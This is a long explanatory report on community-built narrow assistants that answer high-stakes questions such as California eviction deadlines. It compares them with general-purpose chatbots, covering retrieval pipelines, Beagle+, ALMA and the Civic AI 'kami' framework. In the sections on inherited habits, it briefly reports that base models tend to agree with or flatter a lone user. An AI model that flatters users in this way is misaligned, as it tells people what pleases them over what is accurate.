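# Community-built narrow assistants for high-stakes information

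## What a community-built narrow assistant is and how it works

A community-built narrow assistant is a chatbot that answers questions on one subject for one place or group of people. It answers from documents chosen by an organization those people already rely on. A tenants' group, a network of clinics, a legal aid office or a refugee service could run one. A close example is *Beagle+*, run by People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia. It answers everyday legal questions from the free legal information that the school publishes and volunteer lawyers check.

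These assistants provide high-stakes information, meaning answers that can harm a person's health, income, housing, legal status or safety if they are wrong, incomplete or out of date. Someone who needs such an answer can also ask a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that one company builds to answer questions on any subject. Both kinds of assistant run on a base model, the large language model (usually a company's) that writes the sentences. Beagle+, for example, runs on one of OpenAI's models, as ChatGPT does. The two kinds differ in what people build around the model.

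A narrow assistant keeps to one subject, place or group of users, and its builders intend it to refuse other questions or redirect them. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, describe any specialised search system by who is searching, for what task, and in what content. For example, a California tenant might search the state's current eviction rules for a court deadline. The user and task matter because restricting the documents does not by itself make a good specialised tool. A housing lawyer may need the same statute as the tenant, but to find a section number rather than a date.

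The documents form a curated corpus if named people have chosen them, checked them and committed to keeping them current, which is the hardest part. A folder of leaflets that a volunteer uploaded in 2024 and nobody has opened since is not a curated corpus, even if the leaflets were good when they were uploaded.

### Narrow scope, curated sources, community control

Scope determines which questions the tool takes, curation determines where its answers come from, and control determines who can change either. A tool can have any one of these properties without the others, though people often conflate them.

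Carebot, a companion for young adults who look after someone, is narrow but lacks curated sources and community control. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) reports that it was trained on 9,500 artificial conversations and that the final version consults no documents. Interviews with real caregivers supplied examples for those conversations, but the caregivers did not control the assistant. A large employer's internal assistant may have only curated sources. It answers questions about payroll, travel and software from documents the company maintains, and no community has a say in it. Te Hiku Media and Masakhane have community control but no narrow question-answering tool. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) cites both as communities that build the technology themselves. Te Hiku Media builds speech recognition by and for Māori people, and Masakhane builds AI by and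 for Africans.

Many assistants are narrow and curated but not community-built. One example is an assistant that a company sells to doctors, with answers drawn from medical journals. Another is CanLII Search+, a legal research system that, according to LawNow, draws on its own database of Canadian case law, legislation and commentary. A third is AVA, which Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* discusses alongside Beagle+ and which belongs to the Alaska court system, a public body.

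Tools that use a community's own words are harder to classify. ChatCommunity, the system in *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (2026), uses posts by members of the data-science site Kaggle to answer programming questions, and shows the members' profile pictures next to their posts. Researchers designed and built the tool, and writing the posts gave members no power over it.

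### Degrees of community control

"Community-built" therefore needs a statement of degree each time someone uses it. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish projects that consult the people affected, include them in discussing options that others have defined, collaborate with them on designs, or let them own the process and its outcome. For a chatbot, the range looks roughly like this:

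- Members test a prototype or fill in a survey. The builders may ignore them.
- Members, or the organization's staff, vet the sources: they decide which documents go in and which come out. This is real power over what the answers contain, with none over the budget or the choice of model. Contributing sources is a weaker version. Queerbot, the Taiwanese chatbot in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), draws partly on articles by members of local LGBTQ+ communities.
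- Members set the conditions for release. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for paid community steering bodies with authority over what evaluators test and what a system must achieve before launch, and wants those rights written into contracts or regulation.
- The community owns the system. It holds the data and the supplier contracts, and it can replace the supplier or close the whole thing down. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts formal authority of this sort at the top of its own four-tier scale, with data trusts, cooperatively owned datasets and enforceable audit rights as the means.

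Whether a community can close the tool is a useful test of its control, because consultation alone doesn't give it that power. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI. In 8 of them, participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose. In none could participants rule out AI as the solution, partly because the sample included only projects that had started out as AI projects. Of the 68 that gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 engaged people only once. The review suggests that a project advertising "participatory design" has most likely asked people some questions about the interface. However, the papers cover robots, classifiers and recommendation systems and predate most current chatbots, so the proportions may not apply to newer tools.

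An organization's control over an assistant is different from its members' control. People's Law School owns its content and has already replaced the technology under its Beagle+ chatbot once, so the organization is near the top of the range. It credits its own staff, volunteer lawyers, two technology firms and a funder with making Beagle+, and describes the British Columbians who ask the questions as a source of feedback. Whether Beagle+ is community-built depends on how far one accepts the school as representing them.

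### How the assistant produces an answer

Beagle+ uses retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: software finds relevant passages in the corpus, and the base model writes its answer from them.

Before anyone asks a question, software converts web pages and PDFs to clean text and cuts the text into passages, or chunks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises cutting at natural boundaries such as sentences or sections, letting neighbouring chunks overlap a little, and keeping headings and dates as labels. Some models can now take in a small library of documents at once, but *ChunkRank* (2026) points out that cost still rises with the length of the text. Cutting can also separate parts of a rule. If "you have 10 days" lands in one chunk and "do not count weekends" in the next, the search may find only half of the rule. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability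 in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a check, before any search begins, on whether the correct answer has survived the cutting.

The software then indexes the chunks, often in two ways. A keyword index scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, and rare words count for more. An embedding index relies on a second, smaller model that turns each chunk into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. At question time the same model converts the question, and the software compares the two lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

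$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the vectors for question $q$ and passage $p$ point in nearly the same direction. Verberne and colleagues give the example of a search for "bike path", which a pure keyword system will not match to a document about "bicycle paths". An embedding search can make that match, but it is less dependable for exact strings, such as the number of a court form, which is a good reason to keep both indexes.

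Many systems then merge the results of both searches and pass them to a reranker, a model that reads the question and a candidate passage together and scores the pair. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes this method as more precise than comparing embeddings. Only the top few passages go forward. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) reports that the team tried ten passages of about 200 words, then five, and in one configuration three entire web pages.

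The software then combines the organization's standing instructions, the chosen passages and the user's question into a prompt, and the base model writes the answer. An answer is *faithful* if it contains only what the passages support. Retrieval reduces invented material but doesn't eliminate it, because the model still produces text word by word according to probabilities. Faithfulness also doesn't help when the passage itself is wrong, since the model "will faithfully quote the wrong passage" (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026).

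Small decisions at this stage can affect the answers. At one point the People's Law School team kept the same model and settings but added two instructions, to link to the source and to write at a grade 8 reading level. The number of answers that its three lawyer-reviewers rated "very valuable" rose from 1 to 10 out of 42. The team tested only one answer per question, on the same questions it was using to tune the system, so the exact size of the increase is not very reliable.

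Citation is the part of the process that users see. A link lets the tenant open the source page and check the sentence against it, but does not guarantee that the two match.

An *out-of-corpus question* is one that the documents do not answer. Builders can instruct the model to decline when the passages don't help, or they can set a similarity threshold. Carebot's developers tried a threshold, adding up to three passages only when the similarity reached 0.60. Below that, Carebot replied without any passages, which is tolerable in a supportive companion. Somebody building a tool for court deadlines would want it to refuse instead. People's Law School included 17 questions that its websites do not answer in its 42-question test, and 9 of those concern topics the websites do cover. These 9 are probably harder to handle, since the search will return passages that look right but lack the answer.

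A refusal is more useful if it directs the user to other help. Beagle+ can explain rights, options and possible next steps, but People's Law School does not let it tell users what they should do, since that would be legal advice. The school refers users who need advice to free and low-cost lawyers. Other builders transfer the conversation to a staff member when a user mentions danger or an imminent deadline.

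### Scripts and fine-tuning

A narrow assistant can also be built as a scripted decision tree, an older method than RAG, in which a person writes every question and reply in advance. One question might be "Does your paper have the word Summons at the top?", with one branch for yes and another for no. A script cannot invent a deadline, but it also cannot handle a situation its author did not foresee. The first Beagle, in 2020, ran on Rasa, a chatbot toolkit that predates ChatGPT.

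Some systems combine a language model with written rules. LogicLease, described in *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025), handles landlord-tenant cases in New York. A language model extracts the facts from a description of the case, and rules in the logic-programming language Prolog determine the legal conclusion. A lawyer can read those rules and find a faulty one, but someone has to write them and update them whenever the law changes.

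Fine-tuning, by contrast, alters the model itself by continuing its training on chosen examples. A popular method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each large matrix of trained numbers $W$ and learns only a small correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. The model then computes with $W+BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, the trainer adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This has made fine-tuning cheap enough for a modest organization.

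Fine-tuning is a poor way to store facts that change. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge stored in a model's weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) explains that RAG keeps knowledge outside the model, so it can be updated by replacing a document. Carebot's developers still preferred fine-tuning without retrieval because most of their documents came from particular countries, while their training conversations covered 20, and because retrieval had not improved replies on average. That seems a sensible decision for emotional support across borders, but it would be a bad one for a tenant asking about a legal deadline.

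### One question, two assistants

Suppose a tenant in Sacramento types "how long do i have to answer an eviction notice". The tenant probably does not realise that the question is ambiguous. City of San Francisco's *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction) Procedures* sets out two steps that always come in the same order in California. First the landlord gives a written notice, for example three days to pay the rent or fix a violation. If that fails, the landlord files a lawsuit and serves a Summons and Complaint. Only the lawsuit calls for a legal "answer". A tenant holding a three-day notice who reads "you have ten days" may miss the chance to end the matter by paying.

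According to California Courts' *What do these papers mean?*, a tenant who is handed a Summons has 10 court days to respond. The count starts the next day and skips weekends and court holidays, so a tenant handed the papers on Monday, March 2, 2026, has until Monday, March 16. If the server instead posted the papers at the home and mailed a copy that same day, the tenant has 10 calendar days plus 10 court days, which runs to Thursday, March 26.

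Until the end of 2024, the basic period for tenants to respond to an eviction case was 5 court days. Assembly Bill 2347 doubled it from January 1, 2025. In the Judicial Council of California's memorandum *Unlawful Detainer* (2024), staff asked for a revised summons form outside the normal schedule so that the form would not misstate the law. Some other documents still give the old figure. An undated copy of *Before you start*, from the California courts' self-help site, gives 5 days. Legal Services of Northern California's *I was just served with court eviction papers* gives 10 court days, but a packet from the same organization, still online, gives 5. Disability Rights California's *Fact Sheet* gives 5, while its self-help guide *Eviction* gives 10. The old figure can harm tenants even though it errs on the side of caution. A tenant on day seven who believes the limit was five may not file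 at all, and the landlord can then ask the court for a default judgment.

Now put the question to each assistant. The tenants' group here is invented.

| Someone had to choose | General-purpose assistant | The tenants' group's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The base model and its training | The company's researchers | A company's researchers; the group picks from the models on offer |
| Which questions to take | The company: almost any | The group: California housing only |
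| Which documents may supply the answer | Engineers built a web search; nobody picked eviction pages | A named staff member added the current court page and deleted the packet with the old deadline |
| How to cut and rank the text | Engineers, for all subjects at once | The group's contractor, who kept the deadline and the counting rule in one chunk |
| What to do about the word "notice" | The company, through the model's general training | Staff wrote an instruction to ask which paper the tenant is holding |
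| When to bring in a person | The company's general rules | The group: its own phone line, if fewer than three court days remain |

Both kinds of assistant can use retrieval. Verberne and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot also have RAG built in and supply links. A strong general-purpose model may well find the current court page, notice that other pages disagree, and ask about the paper without being told to. But only the community-built assistant has someone who decided which pages should and should not be used to answer California tenants, and that person can get it wrong. If the staff member forgets to delete the outdated packet, the tenant may receive the old deadline with a link to a respected legal aid office.

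### In what sense this is alignment

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a model to behave as people intend, and the company that trains the model does most of the aligning. For these assistants, alignment has a more modest meaning that concerns whether the answers serve the people who rely on them, and who decides what serving them means. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that what counts as harm or benefit depends on whom one asks, and that most users have little influence over how companies design these systems. In the tenant's case, people could disagree about what the assistant should say even once the date is right. The California courts list four choices: respond to the case, negotiate, move out, or do nothing. A tenants' union might want its assistant to push hard for responding and to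 mention that neighbours with the same landlord are organizing.

The companies that make the underlying models let developers customize them within limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users, in which developers and users can change the defaults but not the hard rules. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to these rules, a broad group of staff approves it, and the public can comment. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares itself to a staffing agency whose worker takes instructions from a client business but must follow the agency's code of conduct. A community organization that builds on Claude is in the position of the client business. It may restrict the assistant to housing, for example, but may not turn it against the basic interests of its users. Anthropic also wants Claude always to tell users what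 it cannot help with and to refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. Both companies' rules describe how they want their models to behave, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow its own.

A landlords' association could rent the same model under the same terms, give it different documents and run an equally narrow assistant for its members. Whose interests the answers serve depends on who writes the instructions and picks the sources, not on how narrow the assistant is, so the definition should include who controls it.

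The documents and instructions are added to the prompt as text when a user asks a question, and they don't change the base model's trained weights. Any habits from training, such as a tendency to agree with the user, remain. Even fine-tuning only adjusts a model the supplier has already trained. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that collective input should enter much earlier, in data collection, the choice of training objectives and alignment. A group that builds a chatbot on a rented model has no access to those stages. For example, People's Law School relaunched Beagle+ on a ChatGPT model in February 2024 and now runs it on ChatGPT-5.4, both of which OpenAI trained.

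## The case for narrow assistants run by the communities that use them

People who argue for community-run assistants usually start by pointing out how few people shape the large ones. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and formerly its first digital minister, writes that a small group at a few private companies chooses the training data, sets the objectives and defines aligned behaviour. The same group decides whether a model's misbehaviour matters and how to patch it. Tang sees no principled reason to believe that such a group can work out what alignment means for everyone. One of the remedies Tang proposes is "community-scale assistants" tuned to the history, dialect and norms of one community.

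Tang's second complaint is about repair. In a podcast interview (Kamiya and Tang, 2026), Tang, who consulted on Apple's Siri from 2010 to 2016, gives the example of a grandmother in Taipei whose accent Siri does not recognise. Tang says people at Apple cared about users like her, but she could only complain, because she could neither fix the problem nor ask someone else to fix it. That is an annoyance with a voice assistant, but if a housing assistant keeps giving tenants an out-of-date court deadline, somebody close by needs to be able to correct it the same day.

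### Civic AI and the kami

Tang and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, have developed these complaints into a framework called Civic AI. It draws on the care ethics of the political theorist Joan Tronto, who treats care as a continuing process between people. Someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for it, someone does the work, and the person receiving the care shows whether it helped.

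*Civic AI*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, links five of the framework's six principles to phases of care in Tronto's work. Tang and Green added the sixth, symbiosis, because they thought Tronto had explained how care works inside a community but not what would stop many caring systems from competing until one ruled the rest. The last column of the table below applies each principle to an imaginary tenants' group with a housing assistant.

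| Principle | Phase of care | What it would ask of the tenants' group |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | Find out what tenants ask, including those who never come to meetings |
| Responsibility | Taking care of | Name the person who has promised to keep the deadlines right |
| Competence | Care-giving | Test the assistant before release, and be able to trace an answer to its source |
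| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Let a tenant contest a wrong answer and get it fixed |
| Solidarity | Caring with | Be able to move to another supplier, and share warnings with other groups |
| Symbiosis | None | Keep the assistant to housing, and be ready to shut it down |

A system that follows all six is called a *kami*, after the Shinto spirits that each belong to one river, grove or village. Civic AI defines it on its website as a bounded local steward that communities govern, inspect, contest and shut down. Tang describes it as software that runs on an ordinary laptop, stores its memory and record of sources locally, uses a replaceable language model, and has a contract that retires it when the need has passed.

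Software has no natural limits on its scope, so people have to build them in. Civic AI's page on symbiosis prescribes caps on computing power, reach and data retention, an end date, and a ban on widening the system's scope without new authority and local consent. Its example is a chatbot that helps people after a flood. The chatbot's licence lasts six weeks and covers only flood relief, and it keeps personal data for 90 days unless people agree to a transfer. In week six, it transfers its maps, tests and institutional records, but not private conversations, to the city's housing office, and someone switches it off. The operators rehearse such a handover twice a year, and the main public measure of success is whether the system could shut down without trapping its users.

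Giving the software an end date suits flood relief better than eviction law, because evictions will continue after that date. Civic AI proposes retiring the software but passing the duty to provide the service to a successor. For a tenants' group, that succession plan is probably the most useful part of the scheme.

The flood chatbot is hypothetical, but Kamiya and Tang also describe a kami that Tang's family uses. After a health scare, Tang's father began talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o and concluded that the habit helped the subscription business but hurt his sleep. The family then built him a local assistant. Tang's mother wrote its purpose, which was to give him peace of mind and reduce his dependence on the screen. Tang reports that it works well but calls it an "n of 1". The case provides little evidence about whether a volunteer group could keep an assistant's legal information correct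 for strangers.

Tang and Green offer their approach as a complement to existing alignment work. Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* calls the established methods "indispensable", particularly for technical safeguards. In Civic AI's manifesto, Tang distinguishes *vertical* alignment, whether an AI loyally serves the person it works for, from *horizontal* alignment, whether many such systems help people cooperate or worsen their conflicts. Civic AI addresses the horizontal problem. In comments on Tang's talk *Plurality and 6pack.care* on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the framework supplementary because it leaves the core problem of aligning AI unsolved, and others doubted that bounded systems could survive against unbounded ones. Tang agreed that vertical alignment was a separate problem, and responded to the doubts about survival by proposing to shape the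 environment so that defence beats attack. The dispute about survival concerns superintelligence, and a housing chatbot can be worth having however that dispute is resolved.

Tang also does not expect general-purpose assistants to disappear. In the interview, Tang compares them to mainframe computers, which banks and governments kept using after desktops arrived.

### Why participation is hard at the level of the base model

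In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position from research on participatory design. They reviewed the ways outsiders had helped shape foundation models (their term for base models) and used a scale devised by Delgado and colleagues to judge how much power each way gave those outsiders.

Most of the methods scored low. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, contractors compare pairs of answers and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer, but the contractors have no say in what the model is for. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 US adults voted on principles for a model or submitted their own, and the company kept those with broad agreement. Companies also recruit outside experts, called red-teamers, to attack a model and find its weaknesses, but the company decides what to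 do about their findings. An exploratory project called UbuntuAI came closer to sharing power. It proposes that African artists build a dataset of their work together and license it for payment.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the *participatory ceiling* and give two causes. The first is that companies have little incentive to share control, since they answer to shareholders, largely escape liability for what others do with their models, and risk public criticism if they invite advocacy groups in. The second would remain even if a university or a government owned the model. A model meant for everyone needs rules that apply to everyone, but most of what people know is about particular situations. A teacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in their own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" should outrank "conveying clear intentions" for all users.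 Similarly, a tenant organizer knows what people do when they find a notice taped to the door, but a survey about universal principles would not include a question about that.

Their solution is to add places where people can take part. They borrow the names from carpentry:

- The **foundation** is the base model, which no one has yet fitted to a field or a task. Public input continues here, and its developer should also respond to demands from the two layers above.
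- The **subfloor** holds what one field can share, such as fine-tuned models, curated datasets, audits, standards and ways to seek redress. A non-profit, union, local government or advocacy organization would own it.
- The **surface** is a particular tool in a particular place, with its own data, documentation and means of holding someone to account. The people affected help decide what it does, and whether to use a language model at all.

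If a clinic wants a chatbot on reproductive health, the subfloor might supply a model that health organizations have already audited for known biases in how medicine assesses pain. The clinic would then add its own requirement that the chatbot correctly answer the questions its patients ask most. For California evictions, a coalition of legal aid offices could maintain one checked set of state rules and test questions, and tenants' groups in Sacramento and Fresno could each build on it. Neither group would have to check state law alone, which could lower their upkeep costs.

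The subfloor also gives communities more bargaining power than a single chatbot could. A tenants' group with 400 users has nothing to bargain with, but in one of the paper's cases, writers and publishers pool their copyright claims through an organization such as a media union and negotiate with model developers together. The authors discussed each of the paper's three case studies with an expert in the field, but all three are hypothetical, so the framework is a reasoned proposal that still needs a trial.

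### The argument as four premises

Neither Civic AI nor Suresh and colleagues number their premises. Applied to high-stakes information, most of their case rests on these four:

1. A bounded task can be tested.
2. Chosen sources make value judgments visible.
3. People can question an organization they know.
4. A local failure stays local.

A narrow assistant is easier to test. A tenants' group can write down the fifty questions it hears most often, have lawyers agree on the answers, and rerun the whole set whenever it changes a document or a model. Nobody can write such a list for every subject. Community control also improves the test, because the people who live with the answers know which questions to include. Civic AI argues that communities should write their own evaluations for this reason. But users won't always keep to the subjects the test covers. A tenant may ask about a deadline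 and mention an expired visa and a broken heater in the same message, and the fifty questions won't cover that combination.

Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* adds a technical argument for narrowness, drawing on the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Part of LeCun's case is the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no single algorithm is best at every class of problem. The theorem gives only weak support to narrow chatbots, because it averages over every conceivable problem, and the questions people really ask have a lot in common. It also concerns specialised algorithms, and a general model instructed to discuss only housing is still a general model. Tang's claim that narrow models "suffer far less from hallucination" also refers to models trained for one use, which most community organizations cannot afford to build from scratch.

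The second premise depends on curating the sources and being willing to publish the list. If a housing assistant draws on a tenants' union handbook and leaves out the landlords' association's guide, anyone who reads the list can see which side it favors. Whoever runs the assistant also needs to publish its standing instructions, since they can tilt an answer even when the sources stay the same. A company could publish both, so visibility doesn't require community control, but control matters once someone objects to what they see and wants it changed. *Inside the Kami* concedes that no architecture can settle which sources qualify, and leaves that to institutions.

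The third premise depends on who runs the assistant and hardly at all on how narrow it is. A tenants' union that offered its members an assistant on every subject would be just as easy to find and question. Being easy to question matters only if the questioner has some power over the organization, such as a vote, a board seat or the option of leaving for another one.

The fourth premise depends on how many people the tool reaches. An assistant that covers only eviction law can still mislead people nationwide if the whole country uses it. Civic AI's answers to common objections describe many small systems as limiting the "blast radius" of a fault. Using many small systems does make a catastrophe less likely, but it gives no reason to expect fewer mistakes. If one assistant serves a million people and has a 5% chance of carrying a wrong deadline, the expected number of people it misleads is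 50,000. If the same people are split among 1,000 groups of 1,000, each with its own independent 5% chance, the expected number is the same. With one assistant, most likely nobody is misled, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that everybody is. With a thousand assistants, practically never is everybody misled at once, but about 50 groups have a wrong deadline at any given time, and each error has fewer people around to notice it.

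### Inherited habits, shared suppliers and divided communities

The calculation assumes that the groups fail independently. If all thousand rent the same model, and an update makes it more likely to miscount court days, all the groups' assistants can fail in the same week. This is plausible, since Beagle+ runs on a model from OpenAI and the Tang family's kami runs on Google's Gemma 4. Civic AI compares thousands of locally owned kamis to a diverse ecosystem with no central node whose failure spreads everywhere. That comparison holds only if the kamis have different models as well as different owners.

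Tang has two replies. A group can make its model replaceable, so that it can leave a supplier without losing its records. It can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so that the supplier can't alter or withdraw the group's copy. Kamiya and Tang discuss a case where users had no such copy. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it protected people who had become dependent on the model but also took it away from people whose use of it was healthy. Local copies protect groups from sudden changes by the supplier, but they do less about shared flaws, because every group that downloads the same model also downloads its defects.

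Those defects include habits from training, which even a fine-tuned model inherits, as Suresh and colleagues note. Tang (2026) accepts this, arguing in *Democratization* that a country with its own servers has not democratized power if the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing shape its model and governance. By that standard, a tenants' group with a rented model and its own folder of documents has only part of what Tang wants.

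The holders reply that a community can correct much of this from outside the model. It can test for unwanted habits, rewrite the instructions, and change models if the habits persist. Civic AI's manifesto claims that such governance gives people leverage "even when technical alignment is imperfect", because failures become easier to see, contest and reverse. This seems right for a fault that shows up in a test, like a wrong deadline. It is less convincing for a slight tendency to reassure people, which may never look like an error in a single answer. Civic AI also argues that the setting changes how a model behaves. It says a model flatters a lone user who might cancel a subscription, but acts as a mediator when four relatives plan a holiday together. That may be true, but most people who have just received a summons will ask about it alone.

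People in a community may also disagree about what the assistant should do. Some members of a tenants' group may want it to urge everyone to fight an eviction in court. Others, afraid of courts because of their immigration status, may want it to explain how to negotiate a move. Civic AI first separates facts from values. An eviction deadline is a fact, so the group should look it up rather than vote on it. For disputes about values, Tang and Green recommend *bridging*, as in Polis, the software Taiwan used. Polis users agree or disagree with one another's statements but cannot reply to them, and the software ranks statements higher when opposing groups support them.

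Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where 447 citizens met online in groups of about ten to discuss how to deal with fake investment advertisements. Their package of proposals won more than 85% support, and parliament acted on it within months. That is impressive, but almost everyone already opposes fraud, and the result was a law, not an assistant. Bridging finds where factions agree and can leave their other disagreements unresolved. In the tenants' group, for example, everyone might endorse "give the deadline first" and still disagree about what should come next. Suresh and colleagues make a related criticism of Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic dropped the more controversial principles, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first.

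Tang and Green propose further safeguards for minorities. Their bridging method gives extra weight to small, coherent groups, and a faction that still objects may copy the tools and start its own assistant. But leaving takes money, technical help and time, and a minority within a tenants' group may well have none of these. Suresh and colleagues warn that participation of any kind takes time and energy that marginalized people may not want to give. Neither framework settles who counts as a community. Civic AI explicitly leaves open who draws the boundaries of "local", and Suresh and colleagues raise the same question about the boundaries of a subfloor.

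### ALMA, an assistant for newcomers to the United States

The premises can be checked against an existing assistant, ALMA. The International Rescue Committee (IRC, 2025), a humanitarian organization, launched it on November 10, 2025, for refugees, Special Immigrant Visa holders and other newcomers to the United States. ALMA works through WhatsApp in English, Spanish, Swahili and Dari/Farsi. Newcomers can ask it about benefits, jobs, housing, money, documents or their rights at any hour, free of charge.

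According to the International Rescue Committee's *AI for Life Mapping Assistance “Alma” Data and Privacy Policy* (2025), the IRC develops and curates the core content, drawing on material from its own resettlement unit, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write replies tailored to the user. ALMA is not allowed to give legal advice, but the policy lists green cards among its lesson topics, so a user can presumably learn what a green card is, though not what to do about their own application.

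Creative Collaboration's *AI-powered assistant for refugees launches* (2025), a copy of a Mashable news article, describes the design in more detail. ALMA started on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, but the IRC says it can run on any model, which is the replaceability Tang asks for. It relies first on a fixed library of IRC client materials, staff training resources and information from outside organizations that the IRC trusts. It can also search the internet if a request falls outside its scope. Conversations about abuse or mental health go to other organizations or to IRC staff.

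That last feature weakens the first two premises. Once the assistant can search the open web, its task is no longer fully bounded, and no one at the IRC has chosen the pages it finds. Even within its scope, ALMA is hard to test. If each of its six topics varied by state, testers would have 1,200 combinations to check across 50 states and four languages, and they would also have to allow for questions phrased in unexpected ways. The fourth premise is only slightly stronger. The IRC hoped to reach 100,000 people in the first year, far fewer than use ChatGPT, but they are spread across a whole country.

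ALMA does best on the third premise, because a newcomer who gets a bad answer can take it to the IRC. The IRC's clients know it by name, it has local offices, and ALMA can direct people to its telephone line for resettlement questions.

It is less clear how far ALMA is community-built. The Mashable article credits "multiple IRC teams and their clients" with building it, without saying what the clients did. In Switchboard (2025), the IRC calls clients "always part of the development process", but it is discussing aprendIA, an earlier chatbot for teachers on which it modelled ALMA. Educators and local partners helped create aprendIA, in a project with programmes for the Democratic Republic of Congo and Nigeria. Their involvement suggests that the IRC tends to include the people it builds for, but it is not evidence that Afghan or Congolese refugees in the United States shaped ALMA.

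The IRC's own descriptions of ALMA give newcomers a smaller role. *Meet Alma*, the IRC's page for users, presents the assistant as the IRC's creation. Under the privacy policy, authorized IRC staff and contractors can read the chat logs, and the IRC may disclose data in response to legal process, which is serious for people who may have typed in their immigration status. Users can ask to see, correct or erase their data and can complain about how the IRC handles it. The policy gives them no role in deciding which topics ALMA covers, which sources it uses or who reads the logs.

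On this evidence, the IRC consulted its clients and perhaps involved them in the design, but it kept control of the sources, the supplier contracts and the power to shut ALMA down. ALMA is therefore a fairly narrow assistant run by an organization that many newcomers rely on as clients, not as members. The IRC could give them more power without rebuilding ALMA. At launch it was testing ten more languages, and it could let speakers of each one decide whether ALMA is good enough in that language to release.

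## The case for general-purpose assistants

General-purpose assistants already reach far more people than the IRC hoped to reach with ALMA. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. Healthcare Digital's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health* reported the company's earlier figure of 230 million when the health product first came out. Lind (2026), in *The Throughline*, cites a June 2026 Pew study that found 42% of Americans use chatbots to search for information.

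Supporters of general-purpose assistants start from these numbers. Someone who has just received a summons will probably ask the chatbot already on their phone, and may never learn that a local tenants' group runs its own. Crosby Burns, chief digital and innovation officer of Marin County, California, applies the same thinking to public information in StateScoop's *AI agents are swarming. Does your website need an llms.txt file?* Burns describes government moving from "one door" to an "any door philosophy", in which officials don't mind how people get an answer as long as it is accurate.

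OpenAI has some evidence that people won't go to a separate place for health help. In early 2026 it offered a limited group of users a dedicated health space inside ChatGPT. More than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it, so in July OpenAI made the health features available in any chat. If people won't switch to another part of an app they already have open, a small organization will struggle to draw them to a different app. The comparison is loose, though, because a food allergy comes up while someone is planning dinner, whereas a person with a court deadline may be willing to look for a separate assistant.

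### Problems that cross subjects

A parent who loses a job may apply for food benefits on one website and then have to start over on another for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2025). Maryland redesigned its application so that people could apply for several benefits together. In Route Fifty's *How one state strives to reduce the burden of benefits application* (2025), an official named McLoughlin says the team cares most about how many benefits each person receives. Someone who gets only SNAP, the main US food-benefits programme, may discover that they also qualify for cash assistance and for WIC, which helps mothers and young children buy food.

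An eviction can involve several problems at once. The tenant may have fallen behind on rent after an illness, may qualify for food benefits, and may worry that applying for them will damage an immigration case. A narrow housing assistant will address the rent and refer the tenant elsewhere for the other problems, so the tenant has to explain the situation again each time. A general-purpose assistant can consider all of these problems together and suggest a programme the tenant had never heard of.

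Probably the best argument for general-purpose assistants is that some questions need breadth, but those questions are also hard to answer. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models guide people through SNAP, policy experts analyzed where the models failed. Accuracy dropped when a question combined several rules, such as who counts as part of the household, which deductions apply and where the state sets its income limit.

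An assistant can work across several areas without covering everything. Anthropic describes a partnership in which Maryland will use a Claude-powered assistant to help residents apply for SNAP, Medicaid, cash assistance and WIC, and to identify other programmes they might qualify for. That assistant is much broader than a housing chatbot, but it still has a defined job and a state government in charge of it.

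### What a large company can pay for

People's Law School had three lawyers rate the answers in its 42-question test. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* reports that, for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI drew on more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who commented on the model's outputs more than 600,000 times over two years. Physicians also write realistic scenarios for OpenAI, each with a rubric listing what a strong response should do. For a scenario about chest pain, the rubric might include sending the person to emergency care. The rubrics cover accuracy, safety, communication, completeness, use of context and appropriate escalation.

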